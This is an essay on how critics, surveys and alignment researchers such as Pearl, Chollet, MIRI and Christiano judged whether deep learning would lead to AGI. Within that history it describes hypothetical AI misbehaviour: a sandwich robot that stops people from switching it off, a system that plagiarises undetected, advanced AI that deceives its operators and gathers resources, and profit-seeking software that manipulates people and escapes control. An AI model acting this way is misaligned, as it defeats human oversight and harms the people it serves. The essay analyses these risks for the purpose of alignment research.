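Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, had a more mathematical objection. In the 1980s he showed how machines could reason with probabilities, which won him the 2011 Turing Award. By 2018 he had spent about 25 years working out how to reason about causes. Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

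The first level covers questions about association, such as how likely a patient who took a drug is to recover. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid x)$. The second level covers questions about intervention, such as how likely the patient would be to recover if a doctor made them take the drug. He writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$. The third level covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Answering a question on one level with data from a lower level requires assumptions about what causes what.

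An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, and that people with the mild illness are more likely to take the drug:

| | Share who take the drug | Recover with it | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 20% | 50% | 40% |

Of those who take the drug, 82% recover, compared with 48% of those who don't. The drug seems to help enormously. But most of the difference comes from who takes it. If severity $z$ affects both the choice to take the drug and the chance of recovery, and nothing else does, the right formula is

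$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

With the drug, this gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$. Without it, the answer is 60%, so the drug's actual effect is 10 percentage points. If patients instead took the drug at random and it worked by making the illness milder, the table could contain the same numbers, but the full effect would be 34 points. More data of the same kind wouldn't help anyone tell which explanation is correct.

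Pearl thought deep learning was stuck on the first level. He told Axios, in *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, that a program shown a rooster crowing before every sunrise might conclude that the crowing made the sun rise. He wrote that learning systems without a causal model "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". He still saw a use for deep learning, which he considered good at estimating a quantity once a causal model had identified it.

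Pearl's mathematics is right, but his conclusion about AI also depends on the assumption that a network only gets passive observations. A network trained by reinforcement learning takes actions and receives data about their effects. Pearl wrote that children learn about interventions by playing with things, and OpenAI's Dota agents did something similar in a much simpler world. Text also contains reports of experiments and millions of statements about what causes what, and a network can learn from these without working out any causes itself.

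The later evidence fits this explanation. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıçıman et al., 2023) reported that a method using GPT-4 correctly distinguished cause from effect in 97% of pairs, and that GPT-4 scored 92% on a test of counterfactual questions. The variables in each pair were named, such as altitude and temperature, so the model could use information from its training text. These results are strong evidence that such models can answer causal questions, but weak evidence that they can discover unfamiliar causes from data.

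Pearl also suggested a practical test. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said he was very impressed by how many problems had turned out to need only "curve fitting", and that the next step would be a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer an open scientific question. AI systems have since come close enough that people dispute whether they have passed this test. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but a Copenhagen group told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked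 on the questions rejected both results.

Pearl expected people to program models of reality into machines first, perhaps within ten years, and machines to come up with their own models later. He was probably wrong about the order, since developers of language models have mostly skipped the first step. In an interview with XL Semanal (2022), he was still calling for machines to learn about cause and effect, and he said that existing machines only simulated human thought. Nobody can test that claim by looking at what a machine does, because a good enough simulation would give the same answers as real thought.

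### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the widely used deep learning software Keras, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. AI researchers usually celebrated skill at a particular task, such as Go. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program can therefore play well without the general ability that a person needs to learn chess and can also use elsewhere.

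He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses the theory of how long a computer program must be to produce a given result. In outline, it comes to this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

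If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. Training data counts as practice, so on this definition a larger network trained on more data can become much more skilled without becoming more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet hadn't claimed that it does. He wrote that many definitions could be valid and that he wanted one researchers could use. His own definition is hard to apply exactly because nobody knows how to measure everything a system already knows. He admitted that doing so would generally be impractical and recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

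He created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make such comparisons possible. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the rule is to continue a diagonal line and make it bounce off a red obstacle. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, including its height and width, with every square correct. The solver has three attempts and is told only whether each answer was correct.

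The tasks use no language and no facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists think infants know or soon learn about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet made 400 tasks for training and 600 for testing, and kept 200 of the test tasks private so developers couldn't prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make meaningful progress on ARC. He recommended searching for short programs that reproduce the example pairs, using a language with basic ideas about objects and numbers built in. Of the critics discussed here, he came closest to proposing a replacement for deep learning.

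### What happened to ARC

For several years he seemed to be right. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Large language models did much worse. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 5%.

Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through problems in many written steps before answering, and had included most of the public ARC training tasks in its training data. ARC Prize has since brought out two harder versions:

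| Test | System and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | Best competition entry, 2020 | about 20% |
| | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

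The scores of competition entries and commercial models aren't comparable. Competition entries run without internet access and with a small, fixed amount of compute, on tasks that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. The 24% in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is a competition score. Commercial models run on their developers' own computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company and uses a separate, "semi-private" set.

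In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). This measure is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a count of correct answers would be.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare models from different companies, so this score is the better one for that purpose. The 99.9% came from a second harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available over a long game. That score is evidence of what the model can do with suitable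 software around it.

Chollet was right about the techniques of 2019, and even a great deal of scaling hardly helped at first. But neural networks eventually solved the original ARC puzzles without the specialised programming language he thought critical. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that large networks still have persistent difficulty with ARC, but for the original test this was already out of date when the paper appeared.

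Chollet was also too optimistic about what solving ARC would mean. He suggested that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he warned in 2019 that his claims were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect". In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve nearly all of the original ARC but scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Solving the puzzles evidently didn't bring the ability to learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

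Chollet's objection about efficiency still applies, in a changed form. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Current models also train on far more material than any person sees, and nobody outside the companies can check how much of it resembles ARC. By his definition, they may still be less intelligent than their scores suggest. Efficiency is a reasonable thing to care about, but someone who defines AGI by the work it can do may not mind how much data it took.

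### Replacing backpropagation, or extending deep learning

Some doubts came from people who had helped invent deep learning. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that gradient descent can adjust it. Axios paraphrased him as saying that entirely new methods would probably have to be invented, a line that Marcus quotes. Hinton worried about needing huge numbers of labelled examples. He wanted a better way to train neural networks and was not endorsing Marcus's symbolic programs. The capsule networks he was developing that year, which he hoped would recognise objects from new angles, still used backpropagation.

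Language models avoided much of the labelling problem because the next word in a text serves as the label. They still train with backpropagation, so Hinton's doubt about the method was wrong about progress up to 2026, though he had expressed a suspicion rather than a dated forecast.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, proposed ways to extend deep learning in a December 2019 talk called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. Bengio thought existing networks were good at the first but needed new designs and training methods for the second, including ways to represent causes and cope with unfamiliar situations. He wanted to do all this with neural networks. Models like o3, which reason in steps before they answer, later gained something like System 2 thinking, mainly through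 further training of language models and without most of the new designs he had proposed.

DeepMind's position was somewhere between the critics' and OpenAI's. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had a doctorate in neuroscience, wrote with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that "better understanding biological brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines". They gave the example of the DQN, which stores past experiences and learns from them again, much as the hippocampus appears to do in animals. They wanted future systems to have faster learning, better transfer between tasks, imagination, planning and an intuitive grasp of physics. Lake and colleagues had drawn up a similar list.

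In a 2017 reply to Lake and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Hassabis accepted their list of ingredients but disagreed about where these abilities should come from. The group wanted agents to build their own internal models, with as little human engineering as possible. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer outside DeepMind, later described the company as expecting to assemble AGI piece by piece, with each piece needing invention and a lot of compute. This description broadly fits what Hassabis and his colleagues wrote. Because DeepMind expected to need new ideas as well as scale, its researchers could treat the critics' lists as a research plan.

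### What the surveys asked

None of these people represents AI researchers in general. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known survey of the period. The team contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, they gave a 10% chance of this happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years.

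The answers depended heavily on the wording. A smaller group of respondents instead estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. This makes little sense, since machines that could do every task better could also do every job. On the question about tasks, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a combined forecast of 30 years, and those from North America 74. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive.

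The 45-year forecast, sometimes cited as evidence that researchers doubted deep learning, was about timing and not method. Someone could have answered 45 years because they expected deep learning to need decades of faster computers, or because they expected two new paradigms in the meantime. The closest evidence on the critics' complaints comes from the shorter-range questions, some of which drew on Lake and colleagues. The median forecast was 9.4 years for recognising an object after seeing one labelled picture of it, and 8.8 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game, including Frostbite. It was 17.6 years for beating the best Go players with no more practice games than those players had played. So respondents mostly expected some method to overcome the first two weaknesses within about a decade.

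*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a second survey, from late 2019, which used a slightly different definition and found a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2060. Researchers' forecasts had hardly changed in the three and a half years between the surveys, despite AlphaGo Zero, the growth in compute and GPT-2.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported to the Defense Department in January 2017 that the rapid advances in deep learning did not amount to a revolution in AGI. This judgement was about the progress so far, so it could have been right even if deep learning later led to AGI.

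In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% chose artificial neural networks, and a third chose methods that were still completely unknown. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) includes the survey in a history of such surveys. Most of the experts answered before deep learning had become the dominant method in AI, and the surveys of 2016 and 2019 didn't produce an equivalent figure for the years when the argument was most intense.

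## Did agent-foundations researchers expect a new paradigm?

Between 2016 and 2019, MIRI's researchers rarely predicted that deep learning would stall, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later made it clear that he didn't expect scaling alone to be enough. Their writing from those years mostly expresses fear of what would happen if deep learning worked. People sometimes describe MIRI as having bet against deep learning, because most of its work had little to do with neural networks and from 2017 its researchers looked for an alternative to gradient descent. But researchers can also look for an alternative because they expect deep learning to work and fear the result.

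### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

In 2014, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the main problems of agent foundations in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. These problems included how a reasoner should model a world it is part of, how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and what it should believe about mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved.

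The problem about mathematical claims is the easiest to explain. Take the question of whether 1,000,003 is a prime number. The rules of arithmetic already settle the answer, but someone who hasn't done the divisions doesn't know it. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so 7% is a sensible starting point. Each time the person rules out a prime factor $p$, they should multiply the probability by $p/(p-1)$:

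| What the person has worked out | Sensible probability that 1,000,003 is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% |
| It ends in 3, so 2 and 5 don't divide it | 18% |
| 3 doesn't divide it | 27% |
| 7 doesn't divide it | 32% |
| No prime below 1,000 divides it | 100% |

The person learns nothing new about the world between the rows and only thinks for longer. Ordinary probability theory has no room for this. One of its rules is that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

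$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } P(A) \le P(B)$$

The axioms of arithmetic imply that 1,000,003 is prime, so anyone who is certain of the axioms has to be certain of this too, even before doing any division. No real person or computer can meet this standard for every mathematical claim.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found an algorithm, called logical induction, that treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket on a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true. Suppose tickets on claims of the form "the $n$th decimal digit of pi is 7" are priced at 50 cents each. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of these claims are true, so a trader who sells a ticket on every one collects 50 cents per ticket and pays out 10 cents on average. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited money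 while risking only a limited amount. The prices of these tickets must therefore settle near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated.

The algorithm is much too slow to use, and MIRI didn't intend it as a component of a future AI. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 update* (2018) that such work was for "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A few years earlier, he and his colleagues couldn't write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and by 2018 they could. He admitted that machine learning researchers had no practical use for the theory.

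### Messy and principled AGI

A neural network can also learn to guess which numbers are prime or which claims have proofs. MIRI's researchers objected that such a network would leave its designers as confused as before, because its method of handling uncertainty would be somewhere in its weights. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, used a similar example to explain the institute's long disagreement with Paul Christiano.

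Taylor called an AGI "messy" if people found it by gradient descent or some other search for whatever worked, and "principled" if they designed it from a theory of good reasoning. Christiano wanted to work out how to align the messy kind. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to build the principled kind, although they could accept messy parts with severely restricted abilities. Soares confirmed that some of his reasons were similar to those Taylor listed.

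One of her examples of a principled method was minimax, which older chess programs use to plan. The program assumes its opponent will always make the best reply, and chooses the move that leaves it best off after that reply. A person could have invented this by noticing how they think about a game, and can follow why the program chose any move. MIRI hoped to find something similar for reasoning in general, so that designers could explain why an AI system did something and check that the reason had to do with the task they had given it.

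They would have no such explanation with messy AGI. MIRI's researchers thought that a search for capable minds would by default find minds with values very different from people's, and that sufficiently advanced ones would gather resources and deceive their operators. Christiano shared these worries but thought nobody had shown that messy systems were impossible to align. Taylor also listed a reason to doubt MIRI's approach. Good reasoning might be as complicated as biology, with few simple principles to discover, and the success of deep learning suggested that AI systems usually acquire good rules of reasoning by learning them. She found the arguments on both sides at least somewhat convincing.

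MIRI's case for principled AGI is compatible with messy AGI working, and if anything depends on it, because a method that stalls before it produces anything very capable won't produce a system that can deceive its operators. In one of the arguments Taylor described, aligned AI has to keep up with unaligned AI that other people have found by brute force. That concern would make little sense if brute force couldn't work.

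In MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal to donors, Soares wrote that MIRI was "relatively pessimistic about the prospects of aligning advanced AI systems" unless researchers developed new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He was saying what he thought alignment would need, though this could easily be mistaken for a prediction that new paradigms would come. He wrote in the same appeal that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150, and that his colleagues were generally very uncertain about how the field would develop.

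He didn't seem to expect developers to switch to a principled approach on their own. In an online Q&A that October, he said that MIRI's odds of ensuring that the first AGI designs were easy to align weren't stellar, though he was comfortable putting them above 1%. Someone who expected a well-understood theory of reasoning to replace deep learning would presumably have been more hopeful.

### The machine-learning agenda

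In 2016 MIRI also began a second research programme, led by Taylor, on how to align systems much like the ones that already existed. She presented it that year in a talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future AI would in many ways look like more powerful versions of current machine learning, and would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. She also assumed that AGI would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build AGI for limited tasks such as curing cancer. She took existing systems, imagined them getting higher and higher scores, and asked what would go wrong.

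One problem was that a system might become too capable for people to judge its work. Suppose a person scores an AI system's stories, and training makes high-scoring stories more likely. The system could plagiarise without being caught, because copying a passage is easier than searching every book it might have come from. Another problem was side effects. Suppose a sandwich-making robot has a plan with a 99.9% chance of success, and most of the remaining risk is that somebody switches it off. The robot might raise its chance to 99.9999% by finding a way to stop people from switching it off.

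Taylor explained in more detail how a system could recognise that its training hadn't settled a question. A system trained only on photographs of house cats and dogs, for example, can't tell from them whether a wild cat counts as a cat. An existing method called KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") deals with this by keeping every rule that fits the examples so far. The system uses the rules' answer to a new example if they nearly agree, and asks a person if they disagree by more than a set margin.

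In the simplest case, the program has a list of $n$ possible rules, one of which is correct, and the person answers every yes-or-no question correctly. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the program never gives a wrong answer and asks at most $n-1$ questions. But the correct rule has to be on the list, and Taylor pointed out that the real universe won't be on any program's list. Taylor also noted that the method works only for very simple kinds of rules.

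She was trying to get by with a weaker assumption. Suppose that $P(f)$ is the probability that an ideally informed reasoner would give to a possible rule $f$, and $Q(f)$ is the probability that the program gives it. Taylor assumed that for every rule

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f)$$

If $k$ is 10, the program can underrate the correct rule by at most a factor of ten. Early results suggested that, under this condition, a program could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings. This work was still far removed from the networks that companies were training. MIRI's machine-learning agenda was about systems like those networks, but much of the work on it was theoretical.

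The agenda is good evidence that MIRI hadn't dismissed deep learning as a route to AGI, but weaker evidence that anyone there thought it was the most likely one. Taylor wasn't confident that all her assumptions were true, only that they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She said someone could expect AGI to look quite different from modern machine learning and still support the agenda, because the machine-learning parts of the problem were easier to study at the time. She also thought the older agent-foundations problems applied to any kind of system, including machine learning.

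In a comment under the autumn 2016 appeal, Taylor wrote that the agenda was for "a relatively pessimistic scenario", in which there might not be much time before AGI and AGI would be built with technology not much more principled than the deep learning of the day. She called it pessimistic because it would make alignment harder, and she didn't say it was unlikely. She was somewhat optimistic that things could still turn out well.

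Soares said in October that MIRI was splitting its time between the two agendas, and that they differed partly because the researchers who had written them had different intuitions. "MIRI's view" in 2016 therefore usually means the view of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein.

### What AlphaGo changed

MIRI's senior staff moved closer to expecting AGI from existing methods after AlphaGo. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), they wrote that AlphaGo had beaten the best players without a new conceptual breakthrough, and that this lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival people at other things. They concluded that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as difficult as professional Go. Those techniques included tree search as well as neural networks, so they weren't saying that deep learning alone would be enough.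 But their reading of AlphaGo suggests they weren't sure that AGI needed a new paradigm.

They also wrote that earlier dates for AGI had become more likely, which shifted their probability towards an AGI that had features in common with current machine learning. The reasoning is simple. If AGI arrives soon, there is less time for anyone to invent a new approach first. They didn't publish numbers for this, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of resembling current machine learning if it arrives before 2035, and a 30% chance if it arrives later. Someone who raises the chance of an early arrival from 30% to 45% should then make this change:

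$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 42\% \quad\rightarrow\quad 0.45 \times 70\% + 0.55 \times 30\% = 48\%$$

With these numbers, a large change in when someone expects AGI makes only a small difference to how they expect it to be developed. MIRI's views about the date changed moderately. Its staff had no consensus, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

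Six months later Yudkowsky published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". In a passage that MIRI quoted in its newsletter, he wrote that it was "hard to guess how many further insights are needed for AGI". He thought the next breakthrough wouldn't make it easier to guess, because people still wouldn't know how many more they needed. The passage suggests that he expected some further insights, but he didn't say there whether they would replace deep learning or improve it. His main point was that people shouldn't wait for more certainty before working on alignment.

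MIRI (2017) also left the question of paradigms open in its December fundraising post. It said that either a small startup or a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI, partly depending on whether AGI was "a late-paradigm or early-paradigm invention". MIRI was much more confident that developers wouldn't be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without a delay of several years. So it wanted the leading developers to choose an approach they could understand from the start.

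### Yudkowsky's remark about current methods

The best evidence from these years that someone at MIRI expected deep learning to fall short is a remark Yudkowsky made to the podcaster Sam Harris. He said that developers' methods at the time for making an AI do something "do not seem to me to scale to general intelligence" (*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, MIRI transcript, 2018). AlphaZero could play Go, but he said it had no general model of the world and wasn't learning to operate in new situations.

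Yudkowsky said this while explaining why it would be hard to get an AGI to do a particular thing. He compared gradient descent with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them hundreds of smaller goals rather than an explicit goal of spreading as many copies of their genes as possible. Similarly, he said, if developers optimised a complicated enough neural network so hard for some task that it became generally intelligent, it wouldn't have that task as its explicit goal. This argument assumes that training a network might produce general intelligence. He was most likely saying that developers' control over their systems wouldn't scale, and perhaps also that the systems of 2018 were far from general. So although the remark on its own sounds like a prediction that existing methods wouldn't produce AGI, it isn't a clear forecast that deep learning would fail.

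The *2018 update*, published that November, is less ambiguous. Soares used the same comparison and wrote that people could apparently "hill-climb" to AGI while still confused about ideas like optimisation and aiming a system at a goal. Evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and he thought people might do the same with huge amounts of gradient descent. In a footnote, he wrote that the easiest path to an unalignable AGI might go through descendants of current deep learning techniques, and that this might also be true of alignable AGI.

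Colleagues understood Soares to expect that an aligned AGI would probably combine ordinary machine learning for narrow jobs with other parts that didn't look like the machine learning of 2018. MIRI's researchers often came no closer than this to predicting a new paradigm, and the prediction applies only if people manage to build an aligned AGI at all.

None of these documents gives a probability that deep learning would lead to AGI. Soares wrote that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", although many of his colleagues thought an early arrival was at least plausible.

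### What MIRI did bet on

In the same update, Soares wrote that MIRI had begun searching in 2017 for an alternative to gradient descent. He wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent enough that its users could understand what a system was doing and aim it at a chosen task. He thought an AGI built on principles similar to those of current systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

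MIRI hired software engineers to write experimental programs, many of them in the programming language Haskell. It also kept most of its results private, partly because they might help others build more capable AI. As a result, outsiders can't tell how far the work got.

Soares didn't expect the new methods to compete with deep learning on speed or convenience. He joked that they weren't going to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He thought one way they might help was by making alignment possible without changing which routes to AGI were available. He compared this to interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors by giving a lower and an upper limit instead of a single answer. For example, the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This doesn't make calculations faster, but it lets people know how far to trust them.

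MIRI's choice of research is therefore weak evidence of which kind of AGI it thought was most likely. Suppose a researcher gives messy AGI a 70% chance and principled AGI a 30% chance. She thinks her work has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster if AGI is messy and she studies messy systems, and a 5% chance if AGI is principled and she studies principled ones. Studying messy systems then gives her a $0.7 \times 1\% = 0.7\%$ chance of success, and studying principled ones gives her $0.3 \times 5\% = 1.5\%$. She should study principled systems even though she thinks messy AGI is more likely.

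MIRI's plan still depended on finding the new foundations before someone built AGI, and on developers being willing to use them or at least learn from them. An early AGI built from ordinary deep learning was about the worst case for this plan. Soares recognised this when he wrote that if deep learning was already very close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems.

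### After GPT-3

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the search for foundations other than gradient descent had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The update came out in December 2020, about half a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which might suggest that GPT-3 had changed their minds.

Soares instead wrote in the update that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He couldn't tell whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He admitted that the project had failed, but he didn't withdraw the reasons for starting it. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives others had proposed. GPT-3 may have affected their sense of how much time was left, but the update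 doesn't mention it.

In a published conversation from late 2021, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning Dario Amodei's, which he thought was close to Christiano's. He credited Amodei with "something like an advance prediction".

But GPT-3 hadn't convinced him that someone could get human-level performance by simply enlarging the same design to 300 trillion weights and training it on ten trillion examples. Such a network would be roughly 1,700 times as big as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. He said he had specific ideas about how to get AGI that weren't just "scaling up Stack More Layers", a mocking name for making networks bigger. He also thought it plausible that researchers would have to invent designs that made better use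 of extra compute before they could scale to general intelligence. This is much closer to a forecast against pure scaling than anything MIRI had published in 2017 or 2018.

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an example of "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". To find a test that would separate their views, Ngo suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair to the people, because GPT-3 had learned from a huge number of online arguments rather than a textbook. Ngo then asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that it could do this without being able to do science, if it only used points it had read somewhere.

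Chatbots can now sustain that kind of debate, which he hadn't ruled out. His claim that it wouldn't bring any ability to do science is harder to judge. AI systems now do a good deal of research work, and people argue about how much credit they deserve for particular discoveries. But developers have also trained the newer systems with a lot of reinforcement learning, so they aren't simply larger versions of GPT-3.

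In another conversation from the same series, Christiano said he didn't think there was a "core of generality" that GPT-3 lacked, and he expected such systems to improve smoothly until they reached human level. Yudkowsky suspected that this was a large difference between them, but he didn't rule out gradient descent getting there. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had summarized Yudkowsky's argument by the time the two talked that November. According to the summary, the shallow rules of thumb in current deep learning probably weren't enough for plans that could transform the world, but developers who kept selecting for impressive systems would eventually get systems that could make such plans. Yudkowsky corrected several other sentences in the summary but didn't change those claims. He also wrote that if gradient descent could produce useful alignment research, it would already have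 "got to the point of doing lethally dangerous work".

He made a clearer admission in March 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. At the start of 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". The models had made it seem more plausible to some of his colleagues that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

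Bourgon conceded a point about the route to AGI as well as the date, but only for "some of us", and he added that MIRI had already expected AGI fairly soon. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, in about 2032, though one person said 52 years. None of them had to give up the view that deep-learning systems would be very hard to align, and MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about that. The leaders now prioritized policy and public communication over research.

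Gwern Branwen, who had followed the argument since the 2000s, later wrote that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work and had mainly objected that they were black boxes. He thought Yudkowsky and almost everyone else who looked at neural networks in 2008 got the timing wrong. This account fits what MIRI published in 2016–2019 better than the story of a bet against deep learning does, but it leaves out the doubts about scaling that Yudkowsky still had in 2021.

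In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They discussed the book with Harris in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), where, according to an unofficial transcript, Yudkowsky said, "Exactly how AI goes, that's never been an easy call." He had written much the same in October 2017, so he wasn't inventing an excuse after the fact.

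It does make Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence difficult to check. In 2021 Ngo asked him which AI abilities he had predicted in advance between 2008 and 2015, and he couldn't think of any in particular. Ngo wanted such predictions to help show whether Yudkowsky's ideas about general reasoning were precise enough to be meaningful. Yudkowsky answered that his ideas were more like probability theory, which helps people organise what they know, than like Newton's theory of gravity, which predicted where to find Neptune. That may be a fair description of an argument about alignment, but it means that no record of successful predictions supported his confidence about what GPT-3 lacked. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Amodei had at least something like such a record.

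## How did the expected route to AGI decide which research seemed relevant?

Alignment researchers had to decide what to study before anyone could know how people would develop AGI. They could sensibly prepare for the most likely route, or for an unlikely one if work on it would do much more good or would still be useful if AGI came some other way. Paul Christiano argued along these lines in 2016 for studying systems like those that already existed. His argument didn't require deep learning to be the probable route to AGI.

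### Christiano's argument

Christiano's *Prosaic AI Alignment*, published on 19 November 2016, considered "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought that if somebody developed it the next day, nobody would know how to align it. Its developers would most likely use reinforcement learning, which needs a score that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a score. He imagined an organisation run by software that had learned to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments, and eventually neither its owners nor the police could control it. Companies could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. Christiano thought people could probably handle this, though with a significant risk of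 disaster.

He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. This depended on prosaic AGI being likely enough to take seriously, and he put the chance at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have given the same group of learning methods a 10 to 20% chance.

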